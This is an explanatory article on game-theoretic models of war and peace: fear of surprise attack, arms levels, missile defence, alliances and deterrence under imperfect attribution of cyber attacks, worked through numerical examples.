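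To see how S matters anyway, suppose the groups in the example, with V = 80, tried to keep the peace wherever it would be possible under common knowledge. They would attack only below x = −12, where x + 0.9V equals F. Consider a group that sees exactly −12. If it were certain that its neighbour would stay peaceful, it would get 60 either way. But there is an even chance that its neighbour saw a lower value and is attacking, so peace is worth 45, the average of 60 and 30, and attack is worth 50, the average of 60 and 40. The group therefore attacks at −12 and, by the same reasoning, at values slightly above it. Its neighbour can work this out, and attacks at slightly higher values still. The process stops at −2, where both choices are worth 50.

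When π is 8, raising the cutoff from −12 to −2 makes no visible difference, because both values are far below anything the groups are likely to see. When π is 6.5, the same reasoning raises the cutoff from 1.5 to 11.5, which is above the ordinary value of peace, so the groups go to war at once. Because they go to war together, neither receives S. In his doctoral thesis, Chassang calls this the "ghost of miscoordination".

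### Chassang's general result

The model is closely related to the exit games analysed by Chassang (2010) in *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games*. In these games, two players decide in each period whether to stay or exit, and all their payoffs, including those on exit, may depend on a changing state of the world. Chassang assumes that in good enough states a player does best to stay even if the other exits. This never happens in the model of peace and war, so Chassang and Padró i Miquel had to adapt the proofs. Chassang uses the same method as above, treating each period as a one-shot global game whose payoffs include the value of the future, then looking for values of the future that are consistent with the resulting cutoffs.

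Several values may pass that test. Unlike the one-shot games of Carlsson and van Damme, an exit game can have more than one equilibrium no matter how precise the private signals are. In the example, suppose x is normally distributed with mean 8 and standard deviation 1. If both groups expect peace to last, the cutoff is −2. If both expect war next period, V is only 40 and the cutoff is 34, so they attack now, consistent with that expectation. A third equilibrium has a cutoff of about 6.1 and a 3 per cent chance of war per period.

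Chassang's thesis, which contains an early version of the article, shows that such intermediate equilibria are unstable. If the groups believe that the cutoff is a little above 6.1, each group's best response is a still higher cutoff, and they end at 34. If they believe it is a little below, they end at −2. The peaceful equilibrium can therefore survive a good deal of doubt about the neighbour's intentions, up to a suspected cutoff of about 6. Neither condition for peace measures how much doubt it can survive.

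In Chassang's class of games, there is again a single equilibrium if the state of the world varies enough. A small change in the cutoff then hardly alters the chance of war, so it doesn't change V enough to make the new cutoff an equilibrium. The variation has to be large. In the example, a standard deviation of 30, nearly four times the average value of peace, would be enough to leave one cutoff instead of three, although always attacking would also remain an equilibrium.

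The thesis analyzes a business partnership that either partner can leave. For one set of parameter values, equilibria under full information are worth anywhere from 5.3 to 9.9 to each partner. If each partner's information contains a tiny private error, only one equilibrium remains, worth 7.4. When the partnership's returns vary less, two stable equilibria remain, worth 5.2 and 9.5. Under full information, the loss from being left behind does not affect the best equilibrium. Under private errors, a larger loss makes cooperation harder, and as it grows without limit the partners leave immediately.

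In Chassang's model of two people cooperating on a project, private errors can even reverse the predicted effect of wealth. Under full information, and with the usual assumption that risk aversion falls with wealth, being richer makes cooperation harder because the extra income from the project matters less to richer people relative to the gain from cheating. With private errors, the loss from a partner's desertion also matters, and a poor person suffers much more from it. If that loss is at least as large as the gain from cheating, and risk aversion falls with wealth at a diminishing rate, greater wealth makes cooperation easier at every income level. A government or aid agency that considered only the temptation to cheat would then wrongly expect cooperation to be hardest among the rich.

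### War always remains possible

Because W always exceeds S, always attacking is an equilibrium for any value of π, even 800. When the second condition fails, the theory predicts immediate war, because no other outcome survives the private errors. When it holds, the theory shows only that peace can survive. Which equilibrium two real groups would reach then depends on what they expect of each other, and the model does not explain where those expectations come from.

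For a fixed π, both conditions set a minimum patience. If π is 8 and the war payoffs stay the same, peace is possible under common knowledge when δ is at least 0.867, and under strategic risk when δ is above 0.886. The groups in the model cannot communicate. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, proposes a different minimum for players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma who can communicate before they choose their strategies, and finds in laboratory experiments that it helps predict cooperation.

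### Fixed payoffs of war

In the exit game, F, W and S are constants that do not depend on how long peace has lasted or on later decisions. Chassang and Takahashi (2009) drop this assumption in *Robustness to Incomplete Information in Repeated Games* by studying the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where play continues after an attack and the players can decide how to respond. Each period, a player's payoff is 1 under peace, 0 under mutual attack, b from attacking alone and −c from being attacked without attacking. They also allow for any small doubts about payoffs, in the sense of Kajii and Morris, that are independent across periods.

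If the players respond to any attack with permanent war, peace survives all these doubts when

δ/(1 − δ) > (b − 1) + c.

This is the condition Π > F + W − S in other symbols, so the condition does not depend on the particular errors of a global game. Chassang and Takahashi note that in repeated games with two players and two actions, global-game errors are the most destabilising of all the small uncertainties they consider.

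The threat of permanent war deters attackers, but it also makes being attacked much worse, which gives a frightened player more reason to strike first. Chassang and Takahashi suggest punishing only the attacker. After a lone attack, the attacker must stay peaceful while the victim attacks it, until a random draw ends the punishment and both return to peace. With δ = 0.75, b = 2 and c = 2.5, the future gains from peace are worth 3. Under the threat of permanent war, they would need to exceed 3.5, so peace does not survive. Under selective punishment, they need only exceed the larger of b − 1 and c, which is 2.5, so peace survives. Because the victim is compensated, a player does better to stay peaceful in the current period even if it expects an attack.

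In exit-game terms, selective punishment raises S and, if it lasts long enough, keeps F almost as low as permanent war does. It requires an attacker that accepts punishment because it wants peace to resume, and a victim still strong enough to carry the punishment out. The exit game's fixed payoffs are more accurate where a first strike destroys the victim or starts a war that neither side can stop.

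In the model, the value of peace also does not depend on armaments. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), by contrast, a state that arms to deter an attack values the status quo less, which makes other states less secure and in turn affects their decisions.

### No bargaining

In the example, even a successful surprise attack leaves the two groups with a total of 90, compared with 160 under peace. James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to war, unless private information, a prize they cannot divide or an inability to commit prevents it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out that their model contains two of these obstacles, private information and an inability to commit. They leave out offers and payments to isolate strategic risk.

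iiG's *Mutual Fears and Civil War*, a web page on the research project in which the two economists developed their approach, gives a reason to look beyond bargaining. In models where war results from a breakdown in bargaining, a bigger prize gives a stronger incentive to fight, yet civil wars tend to occur in bad times in countries with low GDP. The exit game fits this pattern, since bad times lower the current value of peace. With π at 8, x has to fall to −2 before the groups fight. With π at 7.2, a fall to 5.2 is enough, provided that such falls are rare enough to leave V almost unchanged.

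Payments would still change some of the model's predictions. Suppose each group earns 8 per period in peace, but A is strong and has F = 90, while B has F = 40. A prefers a surprise attack to peace, so war is certain even under common knowledge. If B paid A 1.2 in every peaceful period, peace would be worth 92 to A and 68 to B, and neither would be tempted to attack. Under strategic risk with W − S = 10 for both, this payment is too small, since 2 × 28 = 56 is less than 100. A payment of 1.5 would be enough, because 5 × 25 = 125. B has to pay enough to offset A's fear of being attacked as well as its temptation to attack.

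Two equal groups that fight only out of fear cannot secure peace by redividing its benefits through payments. At π = 6.5, each group loses 5 by attacking a peaceful neighbour. The product of these losses is 25, but peace requires 100. A payment worth t in total from one group to the other changes the product to (5 + t)(5 − t) = 25 − t², which is smaller. To secure peace, the groups would have to raise its benefits or change the payoffs of war.

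## Why stronger weapons can make peace harder to keep

The usual case for deterrence is that weapons change the payoffs of war in favour of peace. If two groups hold equal stocks of weapons and both stocks grow, each can do more harm to the other, so F, W and S all fall. Under common knowledge, peace can last if π is at least (1 − δ)F, and a lower F reduces this minimum. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that in this setting more weapons always make peace easier to keep. Their reasoning matches a familiar idea about repeated games, that harsher punishment gives players a better reason to cooperate.

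*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the same logic to a nuclear first strike, which may destroy the enemy's arsenal but brings retaliation if it fails. Leaving aside the cost of mounting it, the strike is worthwhile only if the gain from success exceeds the harm from retaliation multiplied by the odds of failure. If retaliation does 100 units of harm, the gain must exceed 100 when the strike has an even chance of success, and 900 when the chance is one in ten. Both deadlier weapons and better-protected ones therefore discourage a first strike. But the calculation assumes that a state that waits is safe. It has no equivalent of S, so neither state can strike out of fear.

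### When the victim loses most

Under strategic risk, the smallest π that allows peace is (1 − δ)(F + W − S), so it also depends on the victim's payoff, S. A weapon that lowers each of the three payoffs by 10 makes peace easier to keep, because F + W − S falls by 10. A weapon makes peace harder to keep if it lowers S by more than it lowers F and W together, because the preemptive incentive W − S then grows by more than the predatory incentive shrinks.

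The table compares three levels of arms, with δ = 0.9 and π = 8, so Π = 80. The light arms are those of the basic game.

| Arms | F | W | S | Minimum π, common knowledge | Minimum π, strategic risk | Critical probability | Can peace last at π = 8 under strategic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60 | 40 | 30 | 6 | 7 | 0.67 | yes |
| Intermediate | 55 | 30 | 0 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 0.45 | no |
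| Very destructive | −48 | −50 | −51 | −4.8 | −4.7 | 0.99 | yes |

Moving from light to intermediate arms lowers the surprise attacker's payoff by 5, each side's payoff in an open war by 10, and the payoff of the victim of surprise by 30. Under common knowledge only the surprise attacker's payoff matters, so the minimum π for peace drops from 6 to 5.5. Under strategic risk the minimum rises from 7 to 8.5. When peace is worth 80 to each group, attacking a peaceful neighbour now loses 25 instead of 20, but striking an aggressor gains 30 instead of 10. A group therefore attacks if it thinks the chance of being attacked is more than 45 per cent. Near the cutoff each group puts that chance at 50 per cent, so both go to war at once and get 30 each. With light arms they could have kept the peace, and even a war would have left them 40 each.

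Very destructive weapons make any war worse than living with no income at all, so the payoffs from war are negative. The minimum peace payoff π is also negative, so peace could last even if it were mildly unpleasant. Striking at the same time as the enemy gives a payoff only 1 higher than being struck first, and a group would have to be 99 per cent sure of an attack before it struck.

At π = 8, though, very destructive weapons keep the peace no better than light arms, and each group would lose 130 instead of 40 in an accidental war. They have an advantage when peace is worth less, as at π = 6.5, where they still keep the peace but light arms do not.

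### A model of the damage

The numbers in the table are assumptions. To see where such payoffs could come from, Chassang and Padró i Miquel offer a benchmark model in which two groups fight over a prize worth m. Each group's expected share of the prize is its share of all the weapons. Each also suffers damage D, which grows with the number of weapons on the other side. A surprise makes the attacker's weapons more effective, as if it had α times as many (α is above 1), and the victim's less effective, as if it had only β times as many (β is below 1). If both groups hold k weapons, the payoffs are

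F = αm/(α + β) − D(βk),

W = m/2 − D(k),

S = βm/(α + β) − D(αk).

The shares of the prize do not depend on k, so what matters is how much damage one more weapon on each side adds. Write D′ for that extra damage. More weapons make peace easier to keep under strategic risk if

D′(k) + βD′(βk) > αD′(αk).

The left side is the extra harm to a group in open war and to a surprise attacker, and the right side is the extra harm to a victim of surprise.

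Which side is larger depends on the shape of D. Chassang and Padró i Miquel imagine an S-shaped curve that is flat at first, then steep, then flat again. A tribal society with traditional weapons is on the first flat part, and the arrival of machine guns moves it to the steep part. For simplicity, suppose the first 10 weapons do negligible damage, each of the next 10 adds 10 units of damage, and damage stays at 100 after 20 weapons. Let m be 60, α 1.5 and β 0.5.

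| Weapons on each side | F | W | S | Minimum π, common knowledge | Minimum π, strategic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 45 | 30 | −35 | 4.5 | 11 |
| 20 | 45 | −70 | −85 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 40 | −55 | −70 | −85 | −5.5 | −4 |

As stocks grow, the victim of a surprise attack reaches the steep part of the curve first, because it faces the equivalent of 1.5 times the attacker's stock. With 10 weapons on each side, a victim suffers as if from 15, while a surprise attacker and both sides in an open war are still on the flat part. Larger stocks then make open war terrible as well, which helps peace, and the surprise attacker begins to suffer only above 20 weapons. At π = 8, peace fails for every stock between 8 and 18 and can last outside that range. This dangerous range does not appear under common knowledge, because F, the surprise attacker's payoff, does not change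 until k passes 20.

The paper's theorem on disruptive weapons makes the same point more generally. If the damage curve is infinitely steep at some stock, the minimum π must rise with k when k is near that stock divided by α, because that is where the victim of surprise reaches the steep part. The theorem assumes an infinite slope only to keep the proof short, and a steep enough S-curve has the same effect. Another theorem shows that if the damage has an upper limit, the minimum π is lowest when stocks grow without bound, so peace is then as easy to keep as weapons can make it. In the example, W is still 15 above S because the better-placed side takes more of the prize, but the damage outweighs this advantage of striking first.

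Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that weapons do more harm to peace when surprise is more valuable, but only for the part of the damage curve that bends upwards. At 12 weapons in the example, another weapon on each side makes peace harder to keep. If α were 1.7 instead of 1.5, the victim would already be suffering the full 100, so another weapon on each side could not hurt it further and would make peace easier to keep.

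### Guns and nuclear arms

The model is meant to explain why most people believe that nuclear arms helped prevent direct fighting between the superpowers in the Cold War, but that semi-automatic guns contribute to the chronic civil wars of Africa. In the model, both beliefs can be true. Guns fall on the steep part of the curve, where weapons hurt people caught by surprise far more than those who attack, while nuclear arms fall on the flat top, where everyone suffers about equally.

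This explanation is one way to reconcile two impressions, but it does not yet test either. The paper does not measure F, W or S for any weapon, and the superpowers differed from African armed groups in many other ways. Poverty alone would also make peace harder to keep, by lowering its value.

The model also has a single stock of weapons, while real states own both conventional and nuclear weapons. Safety from nuclear attack may leave room for smaller wars. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, models when this happens, and recalls a dispute between Kapur and Ganguly over whether India and Pakistan's 1999 war in Kargil happened because of the 1998 nuclear tests or in spite of them. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* considers two nuclear states in a crisis over something that neither would deliberately start a nuclear war for. They may still fight over it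 with conventional forces, which affect both the chance of winning and the risk of nuclear war. A high minimum level of destruction in the model therefore does not determine whether states fight smaller wars.

### Does the damage level off?

The argument that enormous stocks of weapons keep the peace depends on damage having an upper limit. Chassang and Padró i Miquel justify this assumption by pointing out that after a complete nuclear holocaust nobody would care how many bombs it had taken. If damage instead kept growing in proportion to the number of weapons, the condition for more weapons to help would be 1 + β > α, whatever the size of the stocks. Every new weapon would make peace easier to keep with α = 1.2 and β = 0.8, but harder with α = 2 and β = 0.5.

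The limit is plausible for nuclear arms. For rifles, it may lie far beyond any stock an armed group could afford, in which case only the rising part of the curve matters in practice.

The model also assumes that W stays above S at every stock. If open war became worse than absorbing a first strike, the players would be in a game of chicken. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) finds that in such a game, conflict can increase as war becomes more damaging.

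### Do the arsenals survive?

Schelling's condition for a stable balance of terror was that each side can destroy the other no matter who strikes first. In the benchmark model, β represents this condition. If a surprise attack disarms the victim completely, β is 0 and the attacker suffers no damage, however many weapons the victim had. In the example, F then stays at 60 for stocks of any size. With 40 weapons on each side, the largest stock in the table, W is −70 and S is −100. The minimum π for peace is therefore 9, compared with −4 when half the victim's strength survived, so the groups fight at π = 8.

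Even if few weapons would survive an attack, large enough arsenals can keep the peace. At π = 8, peace needs about 103 weapons on each side when β is 0.1, compared with 18 when β is 0.5. A government with vulnerable forces therefore has a reason to want far more warheads than it could use.

*The New Era of Counterforce* argues that nuclear forces are becoming less certain to survive an attack. For most of the nuclear age, states protected their weapons by hardening them (in concrete silos, for example) or hiding them. More accurate missiles have weakened the first method, and better remote sensing has weakened the second. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* says planners have long considered a disarming strike, but that a successful one is nearly impossible. An attacker does not know where all the enemy's launchers and submarines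 are, and its missiles are not fast and precise enough to destroy them all. Nikita Lalwani made a similar point in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. A "splendid first strike" would have to locate every weapon, including those on submarines and mobile launchers, and a first strike is suicidal if enough of them survive.

There is a separate dispute over how much of an arsenal must survive an attack to deter it. According to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, optimists believe that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. The example supports them up to a point. If β is 0 but the victim still has a chance q of retaliating and doing the full 100 of damage, F becomes 60 − 100q, and peace can last at π = 8 once q exceeds 0.1. An attacker who is 85 per cent sure of a clean strike is therefore still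 deterred, and so is the attacker's frightened neighbour, but at 95 per cent neither is. Better sensors and missiles are dangerous mainly when they raise an attacker's confidence past a threshold, which is 90 per cent here and would be different for other payoffs.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents the extreme case, contrasting the nuclear standoff with a race to build artificial general intelligence. It assumes that the winner would dominate the loser in every field, so the loser could never strike back, and that holding back would not make a catastrophe any less likely. Without the threat of retaliation, the prospect of greater destruction no longer restrains either side.

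### When states choose their arms

The analysis so far takes weapons stocks as given, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel name the choice of weapons as an obvious next question. In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) let the countries choose. In each period, two countries divide their income between consumption and arms, observe each other's arms, and decide whether to attack. More arms improve a country's odds of victory, and the winner takes part of the loser's future income. It makes no difference who attacks first, so W − S is zero and nobody fights out of fear of a surprise attack.

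Suppose each country values the next period half as much as the present one, the winner gets half the loser's future income while the rest is lost, and each side's chance of victory equals its share of total arms. If war costs each side more than half a period's income, the countries can live in peace without any arms. If it costs less than an eighth of a period's income, they arm heavily and fight immediately, because one war costs less than paying for armies forever. Between these values, there is some risk of war in every period, though peace may last a long time.

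Peace cannot be certain in the middle range. If both countries held equal arms and wanted to avoid war, either could save money by trimming its forces a little without provoking an attack. Once forces are low, however, a country gains by arming heavily and attacking. Jackson and Morelli show that, when the two countries are alike, three levels of arms must occur. Doves arm lightly and are sometimes attacked, and hawks arm heavily and attack doves. Deterrents arm just enough to deter hawks, but not enough to profit from attacking doves. Hawks and doves could not coexist without deterrents. If a country gained by being a hawk against doves, it would gain even more by being one against hawks, because it would also prevent a war, so no country would remain a dove.

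Deadlier weapons can fail to reduce the risk of war even when fear of being struck first plays no part. If war becomes more destructive, there are fewer hawks and more doves, so the two may meet more often or less often. If a hawk becomes more certain of beating a dove, war becomes less frequent because more countries move to the deterrent level of arms, but they may not be better off, since they may spend more on arms.

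The model also predicts that when countries can settle disputes with payments more easily, they will have more disputes, more unequal armies and fewer wars. Jackson and Morelli find all three trends in data on countries from 1816 to 2000, although the decline in wars is weak. They add that explicit negotiated settlements became rarer over the period, which does not fit their explanation well.

Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that arms in this model vanish after each period, as if states hired soldiers by the year. In his own model, weapons accumulate as each state adds up to one unit per period, and both keep building until neither could win by secretly adding one more. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, each state stops at one unit. If it needs twice the strength, each stops at two, and if it needs only a tenth more than the defender has, each builds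 eleven. States therefore build larger arsenals when weapons favour the attacker. In a fuller version, states may fight at the start because they expect the build-up to cost more than a war.

Fearon finds that, between equal states, building up weapons adds no danger and the risk comes from failing to keep up. This result assumes that striking first brings no advantage. With such an advantage, two groups in the benchmark example that built up gradually from 5 weapons to 20 would have to pass through the range between 8 and 18, where fear alone brings war. Groups that cut their stocks gradually from 40 to 5 would pass through the same range. Comparing fixed stocks can therefore identify safe levels, but not a safe way to move between them.

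Choosing arms in secret creates a further risk. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) shows that states gain by keeping rivals guessing about their exact strength, even though this can lead to war. Players may therefore create some of the uncertainty about payoffs that global games assume. In a related model, *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019), a challenger decides in secret whether to arm before a stronger rival offers to divide what they are fighting over. Making war less destructive then leads to more arming and more war, because the challenger gains more from being strong. On this point the model supports the standard case for deterrence, since the prospect of destruction discourages the challenger from both buying and using weapons. But raising the price of weapons makes destructive wars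 more likely. The challenger will pay the higher price only if the rival makes stingy offers more often, and an armed challenger answers a stingy offer with war.

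## Unequal strength, missile defence, alliances and intervention

In the comparisons so far, both groups had equal weapons stocks. Real rivals are rarely equally strong, and they also build defences, sign alliances and expect outsiders to intervene. Each of these factors can change greed (the predatory incentive F − Π), fear (the preemptive incentive W − S) or both. Under common knowledge only greed matters, so anything that makes war more bearable for the attacker makes peace harder to keep. Under strategic risk fear matters too, and the same policy may reduce fear by more than it adds to greed.

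### Unequal strength

This example returns to the benchmark model, in which weapons determine both the damage and the shares of the prize, and sets the prize at 100. A surprise attack still multiplies the attacker's effective weapons by 1.5 and halves the victim's. A group facing k weapons suffers damage of 30 if they have their normal effect, 20 if only half of them count, and 50 if they count 1.5 times. Peace is worth Π = 90 to each group.

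If both groups have k weapons, a surprise attacker gets 75 − 20 = 55, each side in an open war gets 50 − 30 = 20, and the victim of a surprise attack gets 25 − 50 = −25. Neither group is greedy, since attacking a peaceful neighbour leaves the attacker 35 worse off than peace. But a group that expects to be attacked does 20 − (−25) = 45 better by attacking too. Because this preemptive incentive is larger than 35, the groups fight and get 20 each.

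Suppose one group becomes overwhelmingly stronger while the other keeps its k weapons. The stronger group wins practically the whole prize however the war starts, so its payoffs are F = 80, W = 70 and S = 50. It is greedier, because attacking a peaceful neighbour now loses it only 10, but it has less to fear. The weaker group wins practically nothing and suffers as much damage as weapons can do, whether it strikes first, at the same time or second, so its preemptive incentive is zero. Because the peace condition for unequal groups multiplies the two preemptive incentives, this zero removes fear as a cause of war, and peace can survive.

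The advantage does not have to be overwhelming. The next table assumes that damage levels off at 60 once a group faces twice k or more.

| Stronger group's weapons | Fear, stronger group | Fear, weaker group | Minimum Π, common knowledge | Minimum Π, strategic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 45 | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| 2k | 46.7 | 19.0 | 65.7 | 82.6 |
| 3k | 45 | 15 | 70 | 78.6 |
| 10k | 34.0 | 5.9 | 76.8 | 78.5 |
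| Overwhelming | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Under common knowledge, unequal strength only makes peace harder to sustain. The minimum Π needed for peace depends on the group with more to gain from attacking, and the stronger group's gain rises with each increase in inequality. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that this always holds in their model. Under strategic risk, doubling one group's stock is enough to keep the peace at Π = 90. Most of the improvement comes from the weaker group, which has little to gain from striking first against an opponent that will defeat it anyway.

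But the weaker group must keep its weapons. A stronger group that attacks by surprise gets the prize of 100 minus the damage that half the weaker group's weapons can do. That damage must exceed 10 to make attacking worse than peace. If the weaker group disarms, the attack is worth 100 and the stronger group attacks out of greed. An outsider could therefore end the peace in this example either by disarming the weaker group or by arming it until the two were equal. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that "restrained superiority" may be safest, and that policies to level the playing field may be misguided.

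This advice holds only within limits. Below Π = 80 the overwhelmingly stronger group attacks anyway, and above 100 equal groups can keep the peace too. The advice also requires damage to level off as weapons are added. If damage kept growing in proportion to the number of weapons, the weaker group would fear a surprise attack more as its neighbour grew stronger, and in the example peace would eventually fail again. A group that sees its neighbour pulling ahead might also start a preventive war before the gap opens.

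The model also gives both groups the same income from peace, however strong they are. *The strategy and technology of conflict* drops this assumption in a bargaining game over territory between an established power and a weaker, rising one. If each side's share of the land initially matches its strength, a small gain in strength for the rising power makes conflict more likely. The rising power becomes bolder and the established power more cautious, but the increase in boldness is larger because extra land is worth more to the side that has little. Once the rising power is strong enough, further gains make conflict less likely because the established power gives way. In that game, the risk of conflict comes from a mismatch between strength and land, so two unequal powers can be quite stable if the stronger one already has more land.

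### Missile defence

In 2002 President George W. Bush began to deploy a ballistic missile defence system, which meant leaving the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Russia and China jointly condemned the plans in 2008 as destabilising. The United States answered that a shield only reduces the damage from an incoming strike and so threatens nobody. In *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel ask what happens when one of two otherwise identical countries acquires such a shield.

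Since both countries fight forever after the first attack, the payoffs of the basic game (F = 60, W = 40, S = 30, with δ = 0.9) can be split by period. Each country gets w = 4 in every period of open war, while in the period of a surprise attack the attacker gets 24 and the victim gets s = −6. A shield adds h_w to its owner's payoff in every period of open war, adds h_s in a period when the owner suffers a surprise attack, and subtracts h_f from the payoff of an opponent who attacks the owner by surprise.

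The owner's greed rises by δh_w/(1 − δ), because a country that starts a war can now shelter from the retaliation. Its fear falls by h_s − h_w. The opponent's greed falls by h_f, and its fear stays the same. Under common knowledge the shield makes peace harder to keep, since the owner is now the greedier of the two. Under strategic risk it makes peace easier to keep if

h_s > h_w/(1 − δ) − h_f + δh_w h_f / ((1 − δ)(w − s)).

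If h_w is 0.5 and h_f is 1, the right side is 4.45, so the shield must be about nine times as useful against a surprise attack as in open war to lower the minimum Π for peace. If h_s is 3, the owner's F rises from 60 to 64.5, its preemptive incentive falls from 10 to 7.5, and the minimum Π rises from 70 to 70.8. If h_s is 6, the preemptive incentive falls to 4.5 and the minimum Π falls to 69.

Patience makes the condition harder to meet. The shield reduces fear only through the first period of war, the only one in which it matters who struck first, but it adds to greed through every later period, and a patient country gives those periods more weight. With the same one-period payoffs, h_s must exceed 0.05 if δ is 0.5 and 9.95 if δ is 0.95. h_s cannot go above 10.5, or the owner would rather absorb a surprise attack than strike at the same time. Beyond a δ of about 0.952, the shield adds more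 than 10 to the owner's greed, which exceeds the owner's entire initial preemptive incentive, so even a shield that removed all the owner's fear would make peace harder to keep.

Giacomello and Lambertini (2016), in *Defensive Weapons and Star Wars*, object to the endless war in this argument because two nuclear powers could hardly fight for ever when the first exchange might annihilate both. They instead study a prisoner's dilemma in which one period of mutual punishment follows an attack, and peace then resumes if both countries have carried out the punishment. They ask how patient countries must be for this threat to keep the peace.

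If both countries have equally good shields, the required δ stays the same, because the shields shrink the gain from attacking and the harm from the punishment in the same proportion. If only one country has a shield, the proportions change, and it needs a higher δ while its rival needs a lower one. For example, if both need a δ of at least 0.25 without shields, a country that builds a shield stopping 30 per cent of warheads needs at least 0.51, while its unshielded rival needs only 0.12. If the shield stops half of them, its owner needs a δ of 1, which is more patience than any country has.

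In both models, then, a one-sided shield increases greed, whether the punishment is long or short. Only one of them includes fear, because the countries in Giacomello and Lambertini's model know all the payoffs exactly and never worry about a surprise. Their work therefore leaves open whether a shield can reassure its owner, but it does suggest that two rivals who build equal shields may avoid the worst of the problem.

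A shield also affects what a country can demand without a war. According to *The strategy and technology of conflict*, a shield has two effects on the owner's rival. The rival expects more demands because the owner looks tougher, and it gains less from making its own demands because the owner is less willing to give way. If confrontations are games of chicken, as many saw the Cold War, both effects make the rival back down, so countries have reason to spend heavily on shields. In a stag hunt, the first effect makes the rival more aggressive instead.

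### Alliances that help only the victim

Missile defence has the drawback of protecting its owner even when the owner started the war. Chassang and Padró i Miquel avoid this problem with an alliance in which a third country joins the war only if its ally has suffered a surprise attack. From the second period of such a war, the victim gains η per period and the attacker loses η.

If η is 0.5, the member's S rises from 30 to 34.5, so its preemptive incentive falls from 10 to 5.5. Its F stays at 60, because the ally does not help it when it attacks. The opponent's F falls to 55.5. Under strategic risk, the minimum Π falls from 70 to 65.5. Under common knowledge it stays at 60, because the member is as tempted to attack as before. If the opponent signed a similar alliance with another country, the minimum would fall to 61 under strategic risk and 55.5 under common knowledge.

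The arrangement depends on the ally knowing who struck first. An ally that cannot tell, and helps in any war, is no better than a shield. The member's F then rises to 64.5, and the minimum Π under strategic risk rises to 71, slightly higher than with no alliance. An ally that is usually right is still useful. The table compares the other cases with one in which the ally joins with a probability of 80 per cent if the member was the victim, 20 per cent if the member was the attacker, and 50 per cent if both struck at once.

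| Arrangement for one country | Minimum Π, common knowledge | Minimum Π, strategic risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 70 |
| Shield, h_s = 3 | 64.5 | 70.8 |
| Shield, h_s = 6 | 64.5 | 69.0 |
| Ally that helps only a victim | 60 | 65.5 |
| Ally that is right 80 per cent of the time | 60.9 | 67.6 |
| Ally that helps in any war | 64.5 | 71.0 |

Chassang and Padró i Miquel name NATO as a prominent defensive alliance, and suggest that the difficulty of establishing who started a war may be a problem for its expansion. They also cite relations between the United States and Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which replaced a 1955 mutual defence treaty, deliberately omits a collective defence clause. In their model, however, the third country is not a player. It keeps its promise without losing anything, and the opponent believes that it will. An ally with something to lose might use any doubt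 about who struck first as a reason to stay out, which would leave its partner as frightened as before.

### Not knowing who struck first

The victim of a missile launch usually knows where it came from, but the source of a computer virus may be unclear. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers and sees only imperfect evidence of who, if anyone, has attacked. The defender wants to punish the guilty but is worse off if it punishes the innocent, so it retaliates against a suspect only if it is sure enough of that suspect's guilt. A suspect attacks if its gain exceeds the extra risk of retaliation.

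The defender can make three kinds of mistake:

- A false alarm is an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The hackers were working for the party's Michigan branch, which had hired them to simulate a Russian attack.
- In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack. Iran blamed faulty parts, incompetence and domestic sabotage for the damage that the Stuxnet worm did to its centrifuges for more than a year.
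- Misidentification means blaming the wrong party. In 1998 the Pentagon traced intrusions into its networks to Abu Dhabi, suspected Iraq and sent a strike team, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Because the defender can misidentify an attacker, each suspect's choice affects the others. If one suspect attacks more often, the defender will blame it for more attacks and be less inclined to blame the others, who can then attack more safely. Attacks are therefore strategic complements, as in a stag hunt, but here the attackers are hiding behind each other and have no incentive to preempt. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence hid behind North Korea in this way when it used North Korean internet addresses to hack the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

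Unlike a stag hunt, this game always has a single equilibrium. Looking less guilty than the others protects a suspect. If all the suspects attack twice as often, none looks less guilty than before, and the defender retaliates at least as readily. Mutual encouragement therefore can't move the whole group from low to high aggression without some outside change.

Baliga and colleagues show that better evidence doesn't always strengthen deterrence. Reducing false alarms always helps, as does detecting more attacks if the newly detected ones point clearly to the culprit. But detecting attacks that are hard to trace can weaken deterrence. In one example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first, Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent, and Iran misses a third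 of each country's attacks. An attack that looks Israeli has a 76 per cent chance of being Israeli, just enough for Iran to retaliate.

Iran then improves its detection and notices every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. The probability that a Saudi-looking attack is Saudi is now only 38 per cent, so Iran stops responding to such attacks, and Saudi Arabia begins to attack at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so the probability that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli falls to 62 per cent. Iran stops responding to Israeli-looking attacks too, and both Israel and Saudi Arabia attack whenever they can.

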